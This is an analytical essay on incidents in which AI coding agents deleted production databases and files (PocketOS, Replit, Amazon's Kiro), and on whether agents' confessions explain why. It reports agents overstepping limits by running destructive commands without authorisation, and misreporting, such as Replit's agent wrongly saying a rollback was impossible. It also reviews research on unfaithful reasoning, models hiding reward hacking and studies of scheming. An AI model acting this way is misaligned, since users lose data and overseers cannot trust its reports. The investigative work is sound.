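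Railway argues in its release notes, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), that a person hesitates before a bad command while an agent goes on to the next tool. It gives no figures for this, but it could look for them among its own customers. It could compare how often people and agents ask for help after deleting the wrong volume, if it can tell their requests apart and knows how many each group sends.

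Investigators can test this explanation for a particular incident by comparing the tool's raw reply with the text that the harness passed to the model. This would show whether the tool or the harness introduced the error, or whether the model received an accurate message and went ahead anyway.

### An ambiguous request

"Reset the test setup" might mean restoring some settings or deleting everything and starting again. The agent may choose the second meaning when the user had considered only the first. After the deletion, the request tends to look clearer than it was, because everyone now knows which meaning the user needed.

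In the inbox experiment, "Continue" did not authorise deletion, but an agent whose summary described a clean-up could have read it as permission to start. A person who joined the task then, with only the summary, might have done the same.

An investigator would need the user's exact words from the whole session, including anything the user approved. The investigator could then show this record to several engineers who know only what the agent knew and ask what they would do next. If most would delete the data, the request was probably the main problem. If most would ask a question first, the agent misjudged an unclear request, and training could well affect how often it does that.

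### A changed system prompt or default setting

Companies can change an agent's standing instructions overnight without altering the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. In a later investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that this line had lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company withdrew it on 20 April.

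Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

The two changes and the reasoning bug affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Someone using Claude Code that spring could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had released a worse model. Willison (2026) blamed the harness rather than the models. That seems right for the complaints Anthropic investigated, though he relied on the company's own account.

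The effect of such changes on deletions is less clear. An agent that reasons less and writes less between commands has fewer chances to notice a mistake, but Anthropic did not report any measurements of destructive actions. A 3% drop on one evaluation also seems too small to make a careful agent reckless. These changes can't explain the PocketOS deletion, because the agent ran in Cursor's harness, Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected, and all three problems had been fixed four days before Crane lost his database.

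Testing this explanation in another case would require the full system prompt and the settings in force at the time of the deletion. Today's prompt is not enough, because the line in this case lasted only four days.

### A different model, or a badly served one, under the same name

A product name can stay the same while the company changes the model behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, one user reported that Codex behaved normally again after a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The user could not tell whether GPT-5.4 had got worse or OpenAI had been routing requests elsewhere. The user had also adopted a strict routine of backups and approvals, which might account for some of the improvement.

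Sometimes the company has the right weights but runs them incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change on 29 August made it more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
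- A faulty server setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or code with obvious syntax errors.
- A fault in the software that prepares models for Google's chips could remove the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this only for the small model Haiku 3.5.

The routing bug sent at least one message to the wrong type of server for about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period, and their later messages were then likely to go to the same server. So two people using the product on the same afternoon could honestly disagree about whether it had got worse.

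The third bug shows how a serving fault could in principle cause a deletion. Suppose a model gives listing a folder a probability of 95% and deleting it a probability of 3%. If the software drops the first option, deletion becomes one of the most likely next steps, even though training had made it rare. Anthropic reports no case of this, and neither of its reviews concerns lost data. The reviews do show that users can mistake faults outside the weights for a worse model.

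Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the 2025 bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. An investigator would need the exact model version and the server configuration for each request, and probably only Anthropic has both. Even if those records showed that an unexpected version had deleted the data, that version's training could still have contributed to the deletion.

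### Permission settings and the Kiro dispute

Permission settings determine whether a bad command does harm, but they generally don't explain why the agent issued it. A dispute between Amazon and the press shows how easily people confuse these two questions.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system used by AWS customers. Its four sources said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second approval that such changes normally require.

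Amazon replied that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the incident briefly interrupted one service in one region (Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending) and that no customer had enquired about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

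Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. The Decoder reports another statement, in which Amazon said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if the incident happened in an internal system.

Amazon's explanation may well be correct. Narrower permissions or a second approval might have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. But its published reply does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a misconfigured role can't explain that choice. Perhaps the request suggested it, or rebuilding from scratch was a reasonable plan that Kiro applied to the wrong system. It could also have been a habit from training. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the settings, while the Financial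 Times's sources are anonymous. The internal postmortem the newspaper mentions and Kiro's activity log could together probably settle much of the disagreement.

A similar argument followed in March about outages at Amazon's online shop. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites CNBC's report that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The reports don't show whether the reference was removed to avoid embarrassment or to correct an early guess.

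### Should a well-trained agent have checked first?

Gizmodo accepted Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an agent had made this one. That reply has a good argument behind it, since a competent engineer with too much access still looks at what a command will remove before running it, and asks someone if the answer is unclear. A well-trained agent should do the same, especially when listing a folder's contents takes seconds. Bad settings may explain why a careless command succeeded, and a lost instruction may explain why the model's input contained no explicit ban, but neither excuses the agent for not checking.

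This is largely right, so a bad configuration does not rule out the model as a cause. The inbox experiment gives this some support. In most of the sessions that had lost the instruction, the agent deleted nothing, so losing the instruction did not make deletion inevitable.

The argument has two limits. First, a check only helps if the information it returns is accurate. In the invented case of the test database, the agent did list the contents first, but the harness had cut the list short. Second, a missing check doesn't show what training did. Practice in disposable sandboxes may have taught the model that checking was useless, as the learned-carelessness hypothesis implies, or its training may simply never have taught it to check. Both would be faults in the model, but only in the first case would the sandboxes have made it worse.

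### How much one log can change

A simple calculation shows why a record can matter more than a vivid story. Suppose a deletion has only three possible causes: a habit from training, a lost instruction or a misleading tool. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Training habit | Lost instruction | Misleading tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a report like this one, given the cause | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
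| Probability after reading the report | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| Chance that the log shows the instruction missing, given the cause | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability after reading the log | 5% | 91% | 4% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of the new evidence under that cause, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. After the report, the probability of a training habit is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8), or about 35%. The report barely changes the probabilities because all three causes would produce much the same story of a routine task, a destructive command and a horrified user. A missing instruction is likely under only one of the causes, so the log changes the probabilities a great deal.

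If the log instead showed that the instruction was still there, the chances in the fourth row would become 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95. The probabilities would then be about 50% for a training habit, 5% for a lost instruction and 45% for a misleading tool. The log would nearly rule out a lost instruction but would help little in distinguishing the other two causes, so the investigator would next want the tool's raw replies.

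The result also depends on how often instructions disappear when something else caused the deletion. The table uses a probability of 0.05, which may be too low for a long session. Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped more than a third of the instructions that prohibited something. If both 0.05 figures are raised to 0.35, the probabilities of the three causes given the same log become about 22%, 58% and 20%. A lost instruction is still the most likely cause, but by a much smaller margin.

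The example also treats the causes as alternatives, but real causes can combine. A model made ready to delete files by its training might behave well while its input contains an explicit ban, then delete a user's files once compaction removes the ban. Both the lost instruction and the training would then have caused the deletion, but the log would show only the lost instruction.

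## Does the agent's own explanation tell us why it acted?

Few users have the logs they would need to tell whether an agent deleted their data because of a habit learned in training, a lost instruction or a misleading tool. But they can ask the agent, and its answer often becomes the best-known part of the story. Crane put the PocketOS agent's confession in the title of his post. Live Science also took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the confession, although the article quotes Crane's view that the story isn't about one bad agent.

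These confessions are explanations that agents write after the event. They mix statements about what happened, which someone could check against a log, with statements about motives, which usually leave no record.

### What the two agents admitted

When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it admitted running commands without authorisation and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval, according to Fortune (2025). It also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty.

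Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the PocketOS agent's confession at length. The agent began by repeating a profane rule against guessing, then wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said it had neither read Railway's documentation nor checked whether other environments shared the volume. It also said it had decided on its own to delete the volume to "fix" the mismatched credentials, when it should have asked first.

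| What the agent wrote | What could check it | What the published accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: it deleted the database | The database's log | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
| Replit: a rollback was impossible | Trying one | The rollback worked |
| Replit: its queries had come back empty | The queries and their results | Nothing beyond the agent's word |
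| Replit: it panicked | No ordinary log | Nothing beyond the agent's word |
| PocketOS: its rules banned destructive git commands | The system prompt and project rules | Crane finds the wording consistent with both |
| PocketOS: it did not read Railway's documentation | The session's log | Nothing beyond the agent's word |
| PocketOS: it guessed that only staging would be affected | Possibly its reasoning trace | Nothing beyond the agent's word |

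Replit's agent correctly reported the deletion but wrongly said that a rollback would not restore the database, and Lemkin could not tell from the wording which statement to trust. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent.

SaaStr, Lemkin's company, describes the false claim as deception in its account. But it reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so ignorance is enough to explain the mistake.

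SaaStr's account also repeats the claim that panic was part of the cause. The claim that the queries came back empty is probably more useful because it can be checked. If a log showed empty results before the destructive command, the agent may have concluded that the database held nothing to lose. That explanation doesn't require anything like panic, whether the queries were faulty or something had removed the data earlier.

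The PocketOS agent confessed to more than the rule it quoted supports. It wrote that it had broken every principle it was given, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* repeats the claim as fact. But the quoted rule covers only git commands, and the agent applied it to the deletion by calling the deletion far worse than the commands the rule lists. That is sensible ethical reasoning, but it doesn't show which rules the agent considered before it acted.

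The agent's remark about staging could matter most. If it is true, the agent mistook live data for a test copy. Crane's and Railway's accounts don't settle whether it did. Business Today writes that the agent surprisingly "did not hallucinate", but reports no check of this remark. It also reports that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources, while the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The session's log would show whether anyone gave such a command, but might not show what the agent thought the volume was.

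### How a model writes an explanation afterwards

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the harness adds the question to the conversation and sends everything to the model. The model writes a continuation that fits, one token at a time, as it would for any other request. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the result is therefore another output and not a report on how the model produced the earlier one. He recalls that when New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented for them were real, it assured them that they were.

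The model can usually reread its commands and the tools' output, so it can often describe events accurately. It may no longer have the reasoning it wrote at the time, because some harnesses discard old reasoning and compaction can replace it with a summary. It also has no record of the computation inside the network that made one command more likely than another, because only the chosen tokens enter the conversation.

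Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to show what can go wrong:

1. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE".
2. The software always picks the model's most probable next token, so every run of the game reaches the same internal state.
3. The user asks for the number. For this last answer only, the software picks tokens partly at random.
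4. One run may produce a 7 and another a 3.

The runs were identical until the last answer, so the model can't have settled on 7 in one and 3 in the other beforehand. It could still give a reason for either number if asked. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice or reason.

Deletions differ from the game because the agent really did issue a command. But it may have made up its reason for the command only when asked, like the number in the game. An investigator could save the conversation at the point where Crane asked his question, then ask the model that question twenty times. If the model blamed haste in some answers and a misleading label in others, at least some of those answers would be made up. Twenty matching answers would prove less, because the conversation might suggest the same obvious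 story to any reader.

The model that explains an action may not be the one that took it. A user may paste the log into a new session, or the product may have switched models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested a related case by holding an answer fixed and asking the model to explain it. On some questions the model had given that answer itself, but on others it had to justify one it had not chosen. A user reading a fluent confession can't easily tell whether the model is reporting its own choice or justifying one it didn't make.

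Sarkar goes further and holds that a model can't accurately report its own processing if it has no access to information about that processing. But a model may have some access. As it writes, it can draw on internal states it computed for earlier parts of the conversation, provided those parts are still in its input, so some information about why it acted could survive. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that information reaches the explanation.

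### Why accusations produce apologies

A question such as "Why did you ignore my orders and destroy my database?" already states what happened, which rule the agent broke and who is to blame, so the most natural continuation is an apology that accepts all three. Developers also train models on people's preferences, and OpenAI's research found that models can become overly agreeable when that training signal is too strong.

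In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke reports that Lemkin even asked Replit's agent for a letter of apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke infers from the posts that Lemkin had been pressing the agent until it admitted its mistakes. He advises users to correct a model briefly and move on, or return to the point before the mistake. He argues that each admission makes the model write more like an incompetent assistant, but he offers no measurements to support this.

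*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disputes a claim. The models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. They kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology and 68.1% of the replies without one. So users can't infer much from an apology about whether the model has changed its answer, let alone whether it was at fault.

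William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, received a similar apology after Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus during a job that involved renumbering pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent told him he was right to be angry and blamed its "own carelessness". This wording is weak support for the learned-carelessness hypothesis, because people use the word when they apologise for losing something, and a model might well choose it even after a faulty tool had misled it.

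Models seldom blame anything outside themselves for their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge an author's age, told them the correct answer and recorded how they explained their errors. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, but it could describe a bias fluently without having escaped it. When it judged the texts blind in independent sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

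The models in that experiment had made mistakes, so they were often right to blame themselves. But if models almost always blame themselves, an agent's self-blame after a deletion is weak evidence about whether the fault was in the model or the harness.

### Will a model confess to something it did not do?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by asking fifteen models to each choose the better response in 200 pairs and explain their choices. The experimenter then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

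The low rates seem to depend partly on whether the model can reread its earlier reasoning. In another version, the models at first gave only the label of their choice. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six resisted almost every time in both versions.

Pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but pushed it to change its mind, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials. Wu left two models out of that figure because of a flaw in their test.

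Together these results suggest that an agent that can still see its commands would usually reject a false claim about which one it ran. It would be less reliable if the harness had dropped its reasoning, and even less reliable on matters of judgement, such as whether it had been reckless. This is an inference from choices between texts, and agents may respond differently when the subject is a lost database.

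People also have trouble explaining why they acted. Wu also asked 50 people to choose between responses and secretly swapped some of their choices before asking for reasons. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, shoppers strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but none mentioned its position. Investigators still interview witnesses, but they don't treat a witness's account of an unconscious influence as a measurement.

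Some models also confess to habits that nobody trained into them. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of several traits they had not been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers, and it falsely confessed to three other traits at similar rates. Two Qwen models falsely confessed in at most 1 of 40 answers.

Llama's rate may be a little too high, because a model can have a trait without special training, and many models invent citations. Still, the gap between the models affects how far a confession can be trusted. Suppose that one model in ten has a bad habit and that every model with the habit admits it. If 20% of the models without it also confess, only about 36% of confessions are true, compared with about 82% if 2.5% of them do. Nobody has published a rate of false confessions for the agents in the deletion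 stories, so readers can't do this calculation for them.

### How well explanations match what models do

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation didn't match its internal computation. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. It had probably learned to calculate from practice in predicting text, and to explain calculation from people's descriptions of it. An agent could likewise explain a deletion by describing what usually leads people to delete the wrong thing.

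Prompts that ask for better explanations can make unfaithful ones harder to spot. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. When the prompt first told them to pick out the words that looked like evidence, their explanations resembled people's more closely but were less faithful to what drove the decision. Similarly, a user who asks an agent for a thorough list of causes could get a tidier account without learning more about why it acted.

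However, there is good evidence that models can have some access to their own internal states. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It could hardly have guessed the concept from the conversation, because the concept appeared nowhere in it.

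Another experiment in that work bears more directly on confessions. The researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also inserted the matching concept into its earlier internal activity, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason. This suggests that models use their internal activity to decide whether an act was theirs, and it shows that this activity can lead them to the wrong answer.

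An explanation can be useful without being exact. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that both people and language models were better at predicting a model's answers to altered questions after reading its explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

The PocketOS confession is perhaps most useful for suggesting explanations to test. If the agent assumed that the volume belonged to staging, a clear "production" label should make a model in the same situation much less likely to delete it. Someone could test this by replaying the situation with the label added. Until then, the assumption about staging is a plausible but untested explanation.

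### Models trained to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make such reports more dependable. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer when a system message requests one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer.

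In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required word counts after its sentences but did not make the sentences match them. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all cases, not just of violations. If the model had broken instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to admit nearly 9% of its violations. The training still seems to work well, though OpenAI calls it a small proof of concept.

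A model trained this way might learn to write confessions that convince the reward model whether or not they are true. OpenAI argues that telling the truth is generally easier than inventing a story that holds up when checked. In one experiment, it deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

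Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. An agent that takes a production database for a test copy is confused in the same way. It would probably report that all was well until someone told it about the missing data, and any explanation it gave after that would be a response to an accusation.

OpenAI's result does not make the Replit and PocketOS confessions more credible. Nothing in the accounts suggests that either agent had this training, and their users questioned them after a disaster instead of sending a neutral request for a report. If anything, the need for special training is a reason for caution about confessions from models without it. OpenAI also describes confessions as a check on whether a model broke its instructions, and looks to the model's reasoning to learn how it came to do so.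 Crane could have learned from an honest confession of this type that the agent broke a rule, but still not have learned why.

### Reasoning written before the act

A reasoning trace has two advantages over a later explanation. The model writes it before anyone knows about the damage, so it can't be an attempt to satisfy an angry user. The trace is also part of the model's input when the model chooses its next command, so it can influence that choice.

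*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured that influence. Researchers took an agent's prompt from one decision and attached the beginning of its reasoning from another decision, which had ended in a different action. They did this for 396 pairs, cutting the borrowed reasoning after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. On average, the model then assigned a 60% to 67% probability to the action that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action it had originally taken. The same experiment can't be done with an explanation written after the action, because that explanation doesn't exist when the agent acts.

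But a trace can leave out what influenced the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts biased toward a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the biases lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion in their reasoning, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

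Models that developers later trained to reason at length were better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but still not good enough for us to rely on their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in environments with a built-in way to cheat. The model learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of the environments it mentioned the cheat in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

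All of these models are old by now, and current ones may reveal more in their reasoning. The last result still gives reason to doubt that a trace can confirm or refute the learned-carelessness hypothesis. If reinforcement learning can produce a habit of cheating that rarely appears in the reasoning, it could presumably produce a habit of deleting data that rarely appears there either.

So what a trace includes is better evidence than what it leaves out. If the PocketOS agent had written, just before its request, that the volume belonged to staging and was safe to remove, that would be good evidence of a mistaken belief, and much better evidence than the same statement made after Crane's question. If it had written that the volume might be live but deleting it was the quickest fix, it would be hard to argue that the agent was careful but confused. A trace that went straight from the mismatched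 credentials to the deletion would leave both possibilities open.

### What an agent can't remember about its training

An agent can't report what happened during its training, whether in a trace or a confession. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and so its later behaviour, but doesn't store the practice attempts as events the model can look up. The input for a new task doesn't contain the agent's training history either.

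An agent may give a convincing account of how its training led it to delete data. Models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train AI, so an agent could write that it had practised in sandboxes where deletion had no consequences. The user's question might also have suggested this explanation. A user could probably get many agents to agree with the learned-carelessness hypothesis, or to blame the system prompt, depending on which explanation the user believed.

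Models can sometimes report traits they acquired in training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in tests designed to reveal them. An agent that called itself too quick to delete files might likewise be right. Researchers could check this claim about its current tendencies by counting deletions in repeated trials, but the claim would not identify the practice tasks or scoring rules responsible.

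If an agent writes "this is probably a sandbox" just before deleting a folder, the trace is strong evidence that the agent held a false belief but doesn't show where the belief came from. It might come from long practice in sandboxes or from a folder with "test" in its name, and the agent can't tell which.

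## What can a collection of reports show?

A single report and the agent's own explanation don't establish why the agent deleted the data. Many reports together might be better evidence, because they can reveal patterns across cases. But that depends on which deletions the collection includes, and it probably leaves out most of them.

### How a deletion gets counted

Before a deletion appears in a public incident database, five things usually have to happen:

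1. Someone notices that data is missing and suspects the agent.
2. That person writes about it in public.
3. Other people share the post widely.
4. A journalist writes an article.
5. A database adds an entry based on the article.

Events drop out at every step, and not at random. If an agent deletes a folder of old drafts, nobody may notice for months. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that professional developers may have to keep their transcripts confidential, and that less technical users may not recognise odd behaviour as worth reporting. Some stories circulate only privately. In *Poll*, Sutter writes that he regularly hears about people's experiences with agents from many companies and industries.

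Two deletions at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, show how differently similar events can fare. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo describes asking "the integrated AI agent", presumably Railway's own, to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one, and replaced the disk with an empty one. The old disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. Nobody replied in public, and the user later marked the thread as solved without saying whether the data was recovered.

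In both cases an agent ran into a fault during an ordinary task and deleted a storage volume. But the PocketOS story also had a nine-second deletion, a written confession and rental customers waiting at the counter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists three press articles about the PocketOS deletion. The forum post is a few sentences long and has no transcript, so a journalist would have had little to report.

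An identity helps to separate what agents do from what people report:

**reports = sessions × incident rate × chance of being reported**

The number of reports depends on how many times people use agents (sessions), the share of sessions in which something goes wrong (the incident rate), and the share of incidents that get reported. Only the incident rate depends on how agents behave. A count of reports therefore can't show that rate unless one knows the other two quantities, at least roughly.

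The chance of being reported also differs between kinds of incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents cause 1,000 unwanted deletions, of which 100 are dramatic and 900 are mundane:

| | Dramatic | Mundane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being reported | 20% | 1% | |
| Reports | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Share of deletions | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of reports | 69% | 31% | 100% |

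Someone who read all 29 reports would conclude that most deletions are dramatic, when nine in ten are not.

The same selection can distort conclusions about cause. Suppose a habit from training is behind 30% of the dramatic deletions and 10% of the mundane ones. It then accounts for 30 of the 100 dramatic deletions and 90 of the 900 mundane ones, or 12% of the total. Among the 29 reported deletions, it accounts for 6 of the 20 dramatic ones and an average of 0.9 of the 9 mundane ones, or about 24%. Even if every reported case were investigated perfectly, training would look about twice as important as it is. If dramatic losses instead come mostly from passwords that grant too much access, and mundane ones from careless habits learned in training, the reports will make training look less important than it is.

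### How databases assign causes

Incident databases differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's database uses a definition of "incident" that requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). If a user stopped an agent just before it wiped a disk, the event could count as an incident in the AI Incident Database but at most as a "hazard" under the OECD's definitions. Both databases rely heavily on the press, though the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public.

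The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gathers five press reports on the Replit case. Software labelled the case using categories from MIT, giving the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness", the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". But the field for the main cause is for the entity that "is presented as" the cause, so at best that label describes how the articles told the story. Their headlines describe the agent as going "rogue" and lying to cover its tracks.

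The PocketOS entry has the same labels as the Replit entry, but Replit's agent may have emptied the database as a side effect of a structural update, while the PocketOS agent sent a request to delete a volume. The labels don't distinguish these cases or show whether a lost instruction, a faulty harness or a habit learned in training caused them.

The labels could even mislead someone who used them to test the learned-carelessness hypothesis, which is that agents destroy data because of an acquired habit rather than a lack of capability. A researcher who counted labels would find two cases against the hypothesis, although nobody had examined either case to test it.

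Sidhu and colleagues describe a more careful scheme, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which marks each label as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database hosts this taxonomy and several others, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

Machine-written summaries can add a cause that the sources don't give. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), like Crane, describes the deletion as a remedy that the agent chose for itself. Choosing a drastic remedy that nobody had asked for is a failure of judgement rather than comprehension.

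The OECD's page also explains why the event counts as an incident. That explanation refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database, which fits poorly with a misunderstanding. The page files PocketOS under real estate, probably because of the word "rental", although the company's customers rent out cars. The page marks both passages as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views, but a researcher who tallied causes across thousands of such summaries might never see the warning.

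### The 698 incidents on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected posts directly from X instead of relying on press reports. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes single actions against a user's intentions, so an unwanted deletion can qualify even if the agent hid nothing.

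Their method had four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post named an AI product or company, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. The search terms ranged from "delete" and "without permission" to "holy shit" and a skull emoji.
2. A cheap language model discarded anything clearly irrelevant, which removed 94.6% of the posts and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these transcripts, although they are really posts that might contain one.
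3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that an innocent explanation seemed less plausible than a scheming-related one. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Of the 895 posts, 112 were about Summer Yue's inbox, 11 about Claude deleting a home directory and 8 about Grigorev's course platform. If posts about the same incident had not been merged, Yue's inbox would have accounted for an eighth of the total.

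The researchers took several precautions against false or exaggerated stories. They told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, to assume a mundane error unless the evidence suggested otherwise, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript. They excluded experiments. They also had two human experts score 52 posts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77.

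That is reassuring about the model's judgement, but it doesn't give an error rate for the full collection, because the researchers chose the 52 posts to include clear examples of each kind of behaviour. Genuine cases are rare, so even a small error rate could matter. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in every thousand of the 183,420 posts, about 183 of the 895 would be false alarms. And 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted.

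The merging also went wrong in at least one place. The software grouped five posts about Replit together, and a later review split them into five incidents because they spanned 93 days. One post describes the deletion of a production database during a code freeze, and another is "a later report" of the same deletion. This is almost certainly Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A third post describes Replit wiping a codebase during a test run and lying about it, and a fourth follows that up. The AI Incident Database files an article with the same details under Lemkin's case. The fifth post is a round-up of failures by several agents. The five "incidents" may therefore contain only one event at Replit, from outside the period.

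Four or five extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but the mistake shows that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them, and that it is difficult to distinguish one deletion from another using a screenshot.

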